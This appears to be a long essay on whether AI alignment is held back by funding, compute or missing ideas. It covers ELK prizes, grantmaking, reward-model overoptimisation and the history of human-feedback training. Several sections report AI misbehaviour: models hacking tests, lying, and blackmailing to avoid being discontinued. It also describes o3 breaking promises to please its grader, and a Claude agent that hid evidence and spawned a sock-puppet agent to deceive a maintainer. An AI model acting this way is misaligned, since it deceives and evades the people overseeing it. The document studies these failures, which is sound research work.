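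Wentworth agrees that funders' understanding matters greatly, so he fears large sums from people who lack it. In the discussion under *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a critic asked how $100 billion a year could lead to less progress. Wentworth expected that if a government spent that much, people with nominally relevant but useless projects would soon make up more than 90% of the field, then set its standards and hand out its grants. He thought cancer research had kept advancing despite similar problems because clinical trials eventually show which treatments work, and alignment has no equally good test. He was confident that the money would do at least ten times less good than simple multiplication suggests. He also thought it would probably do net harm, counting its contribution to more capable AI.

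A critic replied that more secure jobs usually mean more people working on a problem. He pointed to France, which has unusually many permanent, publicly funded research posts for its size and has won 13 of 66 Fields Medals in mathematics, compared with 15 for the United States. Another commenter answered that alignment papers are much harder to check than proofs.

In 2021 there was a similar dispute over whether plentiful money makes researchers pander to funders. Wentworth thought it would, because people start optimising for whatever impresses funders. A commenter argued that scarcity is worse, since every rejection teaches an applicant to guess what funders want, and that under a universal basic income everyone would do the research that seemed best to them. Both effects are plausible. The first is a reason for funders to be more selective, and the second is a reason for them to reject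 fewer applicants.

### What prizes have bought

In early 2022, ARC came close to directly testing whether money can buy a missing idea. It offered prizes for ways to train a model to report what it knows, a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any training strategy that survived all the known counterexamples, and $50,000 for a strategy ARC hadn't considered if it was promising enough or would take a new idea to defeat. ARC also offered money for proposals that came with new counterexamples, so people could earn something by showing why an approach fails.

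According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, 25 people sent in 30 proposals in the first round of ARC's contest, and eight of those people shared $70,000. Over the whole contest, ARC received 197 proposals and spent $274,000 on 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000.

The money therefore bought a good deal of effort and some useful proposals, but not the idea ARC would have paid the most for. In 2026 Anthropic still cited eliciting latent knowledge as an example of an alignment task that is hard to supervise. Soares would have predicted this, but so would anyone who thinks the problem is simply difficult. The contest also lasted only weeks, so it is poor evidence of what the same people could have done with several years' salary.

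ARC also wanted the contest to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute. Jacob Hilton won $10,000 in the first round and shared another $5,000 with Holly Mandel. He is now ARC's vice-president of research. He might have joined ARC anyway, but finding one such person would arguably justify the whole cost of the contest.

An earlier contest shows that a larger prize doesn't always attract more people. *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* records 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries over four rounds. The last round paid out the most, $20,000, and drew the fewest entries. The organisers mentioned the contest's lack of prestige and the time it took to run. Nearly all the winners seem to have already had work or financial support that gave them time to think about alignment, although one developed his entry in his spare time from other research and coursework. A prize of this size probably rewards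 work that would have happened anyway more often than it leads to new work.

ARC's 2026 contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, asks for better algorithms for estimating the behaviour of randomly generated neural networks from their internal weights, and a computer scores the entries. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced a network four times as deep and an increase in the prize pool to more than $150,000. In 2022 ARC had to use its own discretion to judge whether an entry contained a promising idea. Four years later a small team had produced a question precise enough for strangers to compete on with little need for such judgement. This fits quite well with Soares's division of the work into slow conceptual effort, followed by a problem that many people can attack at once. The work will count as progress on alignment only if ARC is right that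 explaining networks in this way helps to align them.

### From spare money to a shortage

In 2021 donors apparently had money for AI safety that they could not find good ways to spend. *How to turn money into AI safety?* blamed a shortage of training, vetting and research groups, and assumed that there were plenty of talented people. Wentworth replied that the obstacle was the field's confusion about the problem. In Wentworth's view, nobody could write the textbook because nobody knew what should go into it, and organisations couldn't absorb many more people because they didn't know how to divide the problem into parts.

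Even then, some researchers had immediate uses for the money. A member of a university safety laboratory said the lab had no research engineers and some projects had been waiting for more than a year. Another commenter knew of a top French machine-learning student who had applied for many safety positions without getting one. Parts of the field may therefore have lacked money even if the field as a whole was short of ideas.

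By July 2023 the field had gone from "talent-limited" to "funding-limited". One funding round, Lightspeed Grants, had $5 million to give away and received 600 applications asking for about $150 million in total. Commenters on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* mostly blamed FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable fund had spent freely and drawn many people into the field. When the company collapsed in November 2022, the money disappeared but the people stayed. The change did not come from a burst of new ideas. Because a shift like this can reflect the fortunes of one donor, it is weak evidence about how many good ideas there are.

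It's also unclear whether good projects outnumbered the available grants in 2023. One commenter estimated that only $2–3 million of the Lightspeed requests were for high-quality work, which the $5 million would have covered. But the estimate's range, $25,000 to $25 million, is too wide to show whether the money was enough.

Grantmakers' time was also scarce. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made 53 AI safety grants in 2022, averaging about $1.3 million. The smaller Long-Term Future Fund made 135, averaging $38,000. Open Philanthropy staff told one commenter that they had too few qualified grantmakers to give the money away fast enough. Checking an unknown applicant can take as much work as checking a famous organisation, so a busy funder has good reason to prefer a few large grants to known teams. That is a bad way to find new ideas if the next good one is likely to come from someone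 unknown.

The Alignment Project, the British government's fund, has gone further than most in looking for unknown people. It received applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60 of them, and over nine in ten applicants got nothing. Its reviewers assessed feasibility and "actionability" as well as innovation, and Wentworth would expect the first two criteria to favour Bob. But the winners as a group don't look like Bobs. They include the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI. Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist, and Surya Ganguli also won a grant. They are developing a training procedure whose results follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce.

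In 2026, some teams have plenty of money and others have little. Resolution has a large grant but too few experienced researchers to found teams, while hundreds of applicants to the Alignment Project received no funding. Thinking Machines invites outsiders to propose almost any safety project, but it offers computing credits, which don't cover salaries. This pattern roughly fits Soares's view that people who can lead a new line of research are the hardest to find. It would also arise if funders were bad at telling which unknown applicants could become such people.

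Nobody has compared what researchers produce with a grant and without one. The Alignment Project could do so fairly cheaply, because it funded 60 projects and turned down 41 shortlisted applicants whose proposals had passed a first assessment. In five years, it could check how often other researchers build on new concepts from each group. If they build on those from the funded projects much more often, even after allowing for the reviewers having picked the stronger proposals, that would be some evidence that the money brought ideas sooner.

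## Does Sutton's "bitter lesson" about computing power apply to alignment?

A funder who can't find enough good researchers can still buy computing power. The best-known argument for relying on it comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI systems by trial and error to earn a numerical reward). In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that take advantage of growing computing power beat methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. If the same is true of alignment, people waiting for a conceptual breakthrough may be repeating the mistake of relying on human insight over computing power.

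### What Sutton claimed

Sutton's explanation is mainly economic. The cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially, so researchers can afford far more of it a few years after a project starts. If they plan as though the amount were fixed, they have good reason to build their knowledge of the problem into their methods. This helps at first, but then progress levels off, and someone overtakes them with a simpler method that uses more compute.

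Sutton's first example is chess, where most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game's special structure. In 1997 a machine beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching deeply through a massive number of possible moves. Many of these researchers took it badly and said that brute force was not a general strategy. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, when programs combined search with self-play, playing against themselves to learn to estimate which positions lead to a win. He tells similar stories about speech recognition and computer vision.

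Sutton's thesis is narrower than people often assume. He wrote that using human knowledge and using compute "need not run counter to each other", but that in practice they tend to, because time spent on one can't be spent on the other. He endorsed only some uses of compute, naming search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. He also wanted researchers to keep inventing "meta-methods", procedures that let a system make its own discoveries. The essay doesn't discuss alignment, and in his examples people already knew what counted as success, such as winning the game or recognising the right word.

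People have applied the lesson to alignment in two ways. Some want alignment techniques that improve with more compute. Others want computers to find the techniques.

### Techniques that improve with compute

In *The Sweet Lesson* (2025), Jesse Hoogland, who runs the research group Timaeus, argues that solutions to AI safety should scale with compute. One of the examples is deliberative alignment, in which developers teach a model a written set of safety rules and train it to reason about them in its chain of thought before it answers. The longer the model reasons, the more likely it is to notice that an innocent-looking request breaks a rule. Another example is debate between two models. A longer debate gives each side more opportunities to expose the other's errors, which should make developers more confident that they are rewarding honesty.

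This approach is appealing because the compute that makes models more capable can also strengthen the technique that keeps them safe. But Hoogland adds that the result a procedure approaches with unlimited compute must itself be safe. A model might learn simple rules of thumb instead of the written rules, and it isn't clear that longer reasoning would correct that. A dishonest debater might build an argument so tangled that the opponent can't find the flaw. Prover-estimator debate is designed to get around this, but researchers still need to know whether training reaches the outcome the theory predicts. Applying Sutton's lesson this way therefore creates conceptual work. Hoogland, following Geoffrey Irving, would have theorists work out where a procedure ends up with unlimited resources, and experimenters check whether the theory's assumptions hold in practice.

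Khoja (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, advised focusing on safety problems that scale does not solve. This is compatible with Hoogland's position, though it sounds like the opposite, because Khoja was talking about which problems to choose and Hoogland about what their solutions should look like.

The researcher Noam Brown, in *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, presented a more demanding version on behalf of Stephen McAleer. McAleer thinks a little alignment training at the end of a long run of reinforcement learning is too weak, because the model may learn to recognize the alignment exercises and behave well only in them. He would include alignment training throughout the run. He also expects capable models to outwit the smaller models that monitor them. Brown was less sure, since monitoring a task is easier than doing it.

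### Letting computers find the techniques

Sutton wanted the search for good approximations to be "by our methods, not by us". In alignment, this would mean that people specify what a technique has to achieve and computers try out large numbers of candidates. The AI agents that now propose and run alignment experiments are an ambitious version of this approach, but a much simpler experiment shows where it can go wrong.

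*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) followed up an earlier paper in which agents earned a hand-designed reward for satisfying simulated needs. When the agents were given an easy action that reset their needs, they learned to use it and stopped solving their task, even though solving it would have earned more reward. In the new study, an evolutionary algorithm and a random search with the same budget separately tuned the twelve numbers that define the reward. The researchers then retrained agents on the evolutionary algorithm's chosen reward and added a reset action with no penalty, which had not been available during the search. The reward gave no protection against this shortcut.

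These agents are small, so the result is weak evidence of how often language models would fail in the same way. But the reason for the failure applies more generally. The search compared candidate rewards only in settings without the shortcut, so it could not favour one that resisted the shortcut, and running the search for longer would not have helped.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that safety won't come from a single brilliant idea discovered by an AI scientist, and that developers will need defence in depth, meaning several imperfect protections that compensate for one another's failures. Automated search might still improve each protection, but developers would need a good test for every one.

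### Chess has a correct score

A chess program can play a billion games against itself, and the rules determine who won each one. This remains true however strong the program gets, so extra compute keeps making it better at what its designers wanted it to do. Formal mathematics has the same advantage. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes how the program AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system.

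Developers who work on alignment have only proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they care about. A thumbs-up from a user is a proxy for a helpful answer, and a passed test is a proxy for correct code. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) equates the alignment problem with the mismatch between what developers want and the proxy they train on.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that systems like the champion game players did not progress from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended problems with ill-defined ones. They propose basing rewards on a mix of measurable events in the world and adjusting that mix in response to users' feedback. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. They argue that people can often correct a wrong reward by trial and error. For example, the reward for an AI that makes paperclips would change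 in response to signs of human concern long before the AI used up the Earth's resources. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, notes that the fitness AI could raise its step count by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. Today a developer would notice, switch the system off and edit the reward. Byrnes agrees that this works well for now, but he expects it to fail once a system plans well enough to foresee the correction and hide what it is doing. Whether future systems will have aims worth hiding is disputed. Still, the example differs from chess, where a program can't improve its results by misleading its programmers about who won.

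### How optimising a proxy goes wrong

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a system optimises a proxy harder. The proxy was a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Because human labels are expensive, the researchers used one large reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, on those labels. They could then compare the proxy's score for an answer with the large model's score, which they treated as the "true" reward.

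One of their methods was best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers to a question, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Raising n is a very simple way to spend compute. It also moves the chosen answers further from what the model would ordinarily write, and the KL divergence measures how far. For best-of-n it is, using natural logarithms,

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If d is the square root of KL, the true reward followed the formula

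R = d(a − bd)

R is the improvement over the model's average answer. The number a reflects how much early selection helps, and b reflects how much the proxy's errors hurt as selection gets stronger. The true reward peaks at d = a/(2b). With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 and n is about 147.

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True reward (R) |
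|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 |

With these values, choosing from 24 million answers is no better than taking the first one. Gao and colleagues found their formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed it with an experiment that went up to 60,000.

The true reward probably falls because the proxy has learned a pattern that breaks down in extreme cases. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, the proxy may give long answers high scores, and a search through thousands of candidates will find answers that are far too long. Random noise in the proxy would make selection less effective, but the true reward would normally keep rising.

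More compute helped when it was used on the proxy. Larger reward models had a smaller b, and more training comparisons also improved the true reward. This gives some support to people who hope scaling will solve the problem. However, the experiment treated the large reward model as the truth. Gao and colleagues noted that human labels can differ from what people want, as when a robot hand learned from human feedback to only appear to grasp a ball. A bigger reward model would learn that mistake more accurately, for the same reason that more data didn't help with the swapped diamond.

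### What newer studies found

The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured is common but not universal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in training methods that have no separate reward model. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, showed that, for a broad class of methods, the true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as optimisation increases. They also developed a way to find the best stopping point, but it needs some examples with true scores.

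*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains why a wrong score can be harmless. A proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so best-of-n picks the right one. The errors do harm when they favour particular answers. In an example the paper takes from Wahi, one change to a prompt raised a system's score for giving the right rationale from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had learned to mimic the expected wording and was no more precise at identifying defects.

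Better algorithms can also prevent the fall. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that ordinary best-of-n gets worse when n is too large, and designed a more cautious method that does not degrade with more compute. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, found a simple variant that provably eliminates reward hacking when success is measured by how often an answer wins a pairwise comparison. Both advances came from new ideas about how to use compute. But Huang and colleagues also proved that the reward model's errors limit how good the result can be, however much compute is used.

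Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how that limit depends on data. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence that developers allow, the achievable true reward grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation does not increase true reward. The proof relies on M comparisons involving at most 2M different answers. The data give no reason to prefer any other answer, so a system can do no better than pick the best of those 2M. If quality follows a bell curve, the expected best of N answers grows only as the square root of log N.

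That is very slow growth. If the reward were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%. The proof assumes that the quality of one answer reveals nothing about the quality of another, but real reward models generalise. Even so, when Aouad and colleagues trained real models on that range of data, their formula accounted for 97–99% of the variation in the best achievable reward with noise-free labels. Their comparisons came from a large reward model, so they could generate as many as they liked. A laboratory that needs human judgements can't do that, and comparisons generated by a model reproduce any flaws the model has.

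Reinforcement learning changes the model, while best-of-n only selects among its answers, so reinforcement learning might teach the model to pursue whatever it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) proposes testing for this by training a model on made-up documents that change its beliefs. Suppose researchers convince a model that its grader prefers one style of code, and the model switches to that style. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that the user wants that style too. The test therefore uses contrasting beliefs, so that pleasing the grader and serving the user require different behaviour. If longer training made models side more with the grader, extra compute would strengthen the wrong aim, and curves like those from 2022 would not reveal it.

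### The winning methods were ideas too

Critics of the bitter lesson reply that search and self-play were ideas. The transformer, the 2017 neural network design behind today's language models, was also an idea. Training one takes both that design and more computing power than anyone could have bought in 1970. Sutton concedes something like this when he writes that computing power brought progress once "a means was found to put it to good use". He also mentions that modern vision systems kept convolution, which applies the same small filter across a whole image.

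Sutton's evidence counts against building human knowledge of a particular subject into a system, such as how much a knight is worth in chess. It counts much less against ideas about how a system can learn. So the bitter lesson doesn't refute the claim that alignment lacks ideas, but it suggests what kind to look for. Self-play let chess programs use compute to improve their play. An equivalent for alignment would use compute to produce trustworthy judgements about behaviour that people can't evaluate, and debate is an attempt to do this.

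The lesson is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to write down human values by hand, or to find a simple account of what minds contain. Sutton calls the contents of minds "irredeemably complex" and advises researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares accepts that the fastest route to more powerful AI probably won't reveal much about how it works, but he thinks that without that knowledge people have little hope of aligning AI smarter than themselves. Both could be right, since Sutton's history shows that engineers can build capable systems without understanding them, but not whether they can make such systems safe.

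### A second bitter lesson?

In *The second bitter lesson*, forum writer aelwood (2025) predicts that natural selection will overwhelm clever alignment techniques, just as general methods that used more computing power beat chess programs built on human knowledge. Researchers hope to read an AI's plans and shape its incentives, but aelwood argues that useful agents need freedom to choose their own intermediate goals. On this view, if there are many such agents, those best at getting themselves copied will become the most common, whatever their designers intended.

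The prediction is plausible for any technique that depends on people following a model's reasoning in detail. The comparison with chess is weaker. Search beat hand-written chess knowledge because it was better at the same job, winning games. Natural selection isn't a better way to make AI systems do what people intend, because it favours whatever gets copied. aelwood's argument is therefore a warning that competition could undo alignment, not a reason to think that compute will produce it. The outcome would also depend on who does the copying. While companies decide which models to run, selection will favour models that customers like, and that is another proxy for models that do what people intend.

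### When the lesson carries over

More compute reliably improves alignment only while the measure of success stays correct under the extra optimisation. Some alignment problems meet this condition. McAleer proposes training a monitor to recognise reward hacking by having a second model search for examples that fool it. The two improve by competing, much as a chess program improves by playing itself, and extra compute produces stronger attacks and a more robust monitor. But somebody has to know which examples really are hacks. Brown warned that a monitor might become very robust where developers know the answers and still be unreliable elsewhere.

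This makes it sensible to demand techniques that scale, because a technique that stays the same while models improve will probably fall behind. A developer still needs separate reasons to think the technique will lead to safe models. Computers can also take over the search for techniques if the test that ranks them covers the situations in which the winning technique will be used, including unforeseen shortcuts. Nobody has such a test for superintelligence. Sutton's lesson would apply to much more of alignment if more compute could make judgements more accurate even where nobody can check the answers, but people would first have to find a way to do this.

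## Has alignment advanced by experiment rather than by new concepts?

Many researchers expect to find better alignment methods by trying things on real models, because that is how most of deep learning came about. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that "basically all deep learning progress has been empirical, often via dumb hacks", and he expected alignment to go the same way. One of his examples is the skip connection, which replaces a layer's output f(x) with f(x) + x so that training signals pass more easily through a deep network. Another is the ReLU, which Yudkowsky had used as an example of the kind of simple, robust idea that alignment lacks.

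Aschenbrenner didn't think the field was doing well, and he called its best plan embarrassing. That plan was to push human-feedback training as far as it would go and then have smarter AI systems help. But he blamed a lack of effort. He argued that all the work on alignment up to then would not have been enough to build GPT-4, so the field's failure to solve alignment was almost no evidence about whether it could be solved.

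He also conceded, in a footnote, that alignment will need more conceptual work than capabilities research does. He wanted that work to go into designing experiments that resemble the hard problem, for researchers to run on real models. His favourite example was the 2022 search by Burns and colleagues for truth-tracking directions inside a model. The search started from the idea that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and testing it required a language model.

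Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had more results to cite when he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". He recalls getting nervous early in 2025, as developers scaled up reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often hacked its test cases, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most models of that generation would blackmail people in tests to avoid being discontinued. He described his worries in an internal memo, which he now says has not held up.

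Leike's main evidence comes from automated auditing. An auditing model uses a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, to try to elicit misbehavior from the target model, and a separate model judges the transcript. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much more aligned than the Claude 4 models released in May, and Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. Leike rates OpenAI's GPT-5.2 level with Opus 4.5. His colleagues used ordinary methods to stop models from acting against their operators in tests such as the blackmail one. They made some supervised training data, reinforcement learning prompts and synthetic data for the reward model. From Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the rate of this behavior in the tests was "essentially 0".

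The models may have learned to spot the tests, but there is decent evidence that this was not mostly hiding bad behaviour in Opus 4.5. Leike's team found a dataset that was making the model much more aware of being evaluated, and removed it. The model then became less aware and also less misaligned. If awareness had mostly been hiding bad behaviour, reducing it should have revealed more of that behaviour. Leike says he can't speak for other companies' models.

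None of these fixes required a conceptual breakthrough, but they built on techniques that somebody had to think of. The history of those techniques shows how much the ideas behind them contributed.

### Learning from human feedback

In November 2016 Paul Christiano published a blog post that became a founding text for empirical alignment research (reprinted in Morgan S, 2026, *Prosaic AI alignment*). He argued that people might build AGI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence, that nobody would know how to align it, and that researchers should therefore start working on this case immediately. The post is a conceptual argument about what to experiment on and contains no experiments itself.

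Seven months later Christiano, Leike and four colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one. A reward model gives each clip a score r and predicts the person's choice:

P(person prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that the person picks A is 73%, and with a three-point lead it is 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the choices people made, and reinforcement learning then trains the robot to earn high scores. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took someone less than an hour to make.

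Very little of this was new. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952. In 2008 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had people teach a program to play Tetris by rewarding and punishing its moves, and a few years later Akrour and colleagues trained simple controllers from people's preferences. The 2017 paper described its main contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning, which had only recently become good enough to make this worthwhile.

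Getting this to work well on language models took another five years. In 2019 an OpenAI team collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and used them to train a version of GPT-2. The model learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the article, perhaps because hurried labellers could easily see that a copied sentence was accurate. By 2022 OpenAI had much larger models and about 40 contractors screened for the work. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning for the largest version of InstructGPT used less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

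Roughly fourteen years passed between the Tetris player and a useful chatbot. For most of that time, more money for human-feedback research could not have produced the chatbot, because the language models it depends on didn't exist. GPT-3 had the scale but wasn't trained on human feedback, and it often continued a request instead of answering it. The chatbot needed both the idea and the compute, so it makes little sense to ask which one was responsible.

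### Constitutional AI

Human labels are slow to collect, and labelling harmful answers means reading a lot of them. In December 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the labels for harmlessness with a list of 16 written principles. Their method, constitutional AI, works like this:

1. A model answers a harmful request.
2. It criticises its own answer in the light of one of the principles, then rewrites it.
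3. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers.
4. The retrained model writes pairs of answers, and a language model picks the one that better fits a principle.
5. Those choices train a reward model, which takes the place of one trained on human labels for harmlessness.

The idea of giving a machine written rules dates back at least to Isaac Asimov's robot stories of the 1940s. The idea of having AI systems help people supervise other AI systems is more recent. Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Leike had each published a version by 2018, and models that could read a principle in English and apply it came about four years later. Bai and colleagues tested how well their models could do this by asking them to pick the more helpful, honest and harmless answer in each of 438 pairs. Larger models did better, and reasoning step by step helped. The trend suggested that models somewhat larger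 than their biggest, which had 52 billion parameters, would match reward models trained on human labels.

Here compute partly replaced people. The final reward model learned from about 183,000 comparisons made by a model and 135,000 made by people. The human comparisons were all about helpfulness. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* gives constitutional AI little credit as a solution for superhuman systems, because human supervision still shapes the model that does the judging. Aschenbrenner therefore expected it to hit the same limit as ordinary human feedback.

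### A finding nobody was looking for

Human feedback and constitutional AI began as ideas that became practical only with better models, whereas emergent misalignment began as an experimental result. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that recommended that AI enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same set.

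In one control experiment, the assistant supplied the same insecure code to a user who had asked for it for a computer security class, and the effect disappeared. The model seems to have learned what kind of assistant would deceive a user and generalised from that. Betley and colleagues called the result surprising and left a full explanation to others.

The experiment was cheap, since anyone could pay OpenAI to fine-tune GPT-4o, but it needed a model that had cost a great deal to train. The concepts followed within months. Later in 2025, two teams proposed inoculation prompting, which resembles the security-class control. With this method, developers ask for the bad behaviour during training, so that a model which produces it is following instructions and is less likely to generalise to being a bad assistant. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites evidence that training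 on overt reward hacking also spreads misbehaviour to unrelated prompts, and that inoculation prompting partly prevents this, though it can still generalise in undesirable ways.

A usable technique came less than a year after an accident in the laboratory, much as Aschenbrenner hoped. The accident is also a little alarming, because thousands of people had been fine-tuning language models for years and the field had no theory that would have warned them.

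### Do models aim at the task or at the grader?

All these techniques rely on a grader, a person or program that scores the model's output, and training may teach a model to please the grader instead of its developers. Axel Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for this by planting contrasting beliefs in models about what the grader and the developers want. They used versions of o3 saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

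For each belief they wanted to plant, they generated about 4,600 fake documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. One copy of the model learned from these that its grader prefers double quotation marks in code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. Another copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of programs in which a copy uses mostly double quotes, the measure of whose side it takes is

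gap = logit R(grader wants double, leadership single) − logit R(grader wants single, leadership double)

where logit R is log(R/(1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model follows the grader. Højmark and colleagues used quotation marks and two similar matters of style because neither option is better than the other. Averaged over these and 14 sets of coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour trended upwards during the run. When they set the users against the leadership, with no grader involved, it changed much less.

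In a later, more serious test, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest and can complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 68 |

In each case the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late version was therefore most honest when it believed its developers cared more about finishing the task. Before it was given any documents, it broke the promise about as often as in the 87% condition.

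These effects are large and based on roughly 300 attempts per condition, but they come from one training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the study as a course project, using Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The project found no such effect. Longer training evidently doesn't have to produce a model that tries to please its grader, and it would be useful to know what was different about o3.

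This failure may partly reflect missing effort rather than a missing concept, since these versions of o3 had received no safety training. The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal is to add training cases in which the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour. But a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants will pass those cases too, so training has nothing to correct. This is the same problem as the human simulator in the vault example, and there is now some evidence that training can produce something like it. Højmark and colleagues also suspect that safety training may only teach such a model what graders reward in particular settings. Nobody knows how to reward the right aim rather than the right output, and that looks like a missing concept. But researchers can now at least measure whether a proposed remedy works.

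### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, to do more complex work in ChatGPT and its coding product with less human help. It cancelled the launch in September after safety concerns arose during internal testing, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the scope its users had authorised, and the other whether it reported what it had done.

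This is weaker evidence for a missing concept. Testers could see both faults, and Leike's team fixed faults of that kind with more data and training. It does count against assuming that each new model will be better aligned than the last, which had been the pattern at Anthropic in 2025. As for haste, OpenAI's tests worked this time, and it acted on them by giving up a planned release.

### Christiano's warning

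Two months later Christiano, who had helped invent human-feedback training and had just joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, gave three lectures in Toronto. He opened by warning of a high risk that AI systems will take over within three years, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). He thinks the odds are "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and the chance of superintelligence in that time at perhaps one in three if nobody slows down.

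Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, retells an example from Christiano's lectures, taken from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute earlier in the year. A Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer got in the way, it hid evidence and created a second agent that posed as a user of the product and vouched for the request. In January Leike had reported that this general kind of misbehaviour had fallen to essentially zero in Anthropic's tests. Both reports can be accurate, because a model that passes the tests its developers thought of may still misbehave in a situation they didn't think of. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano added that models already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for.

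Christiano's complaint is mostly about haste. He wants laboratories to stop work on better algorithms, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him: "I think they should stop that right now". One of his reasons is that the laboratories' security is too weak, so thieves might steal a dangerous system even if the company that built it tried to hold it back.

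But slowing down helps only if people can use the time, and on that question Christiano is closer to the pessimists. In Patel's summary, he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to be enough for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will work out the rest themselves.

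Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, puts more weight on effort. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes him as writing that risk is "very elastic to how much people try". He thinks that existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with enough political will for international coordination and large investments in safety. If the elasticity is as high as he believes, missing ideas can't be holding alignment back much. His figure depends on coordination as well as spending, so it doesn't show what money alone would achieve.

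### Theory that came out of experiments

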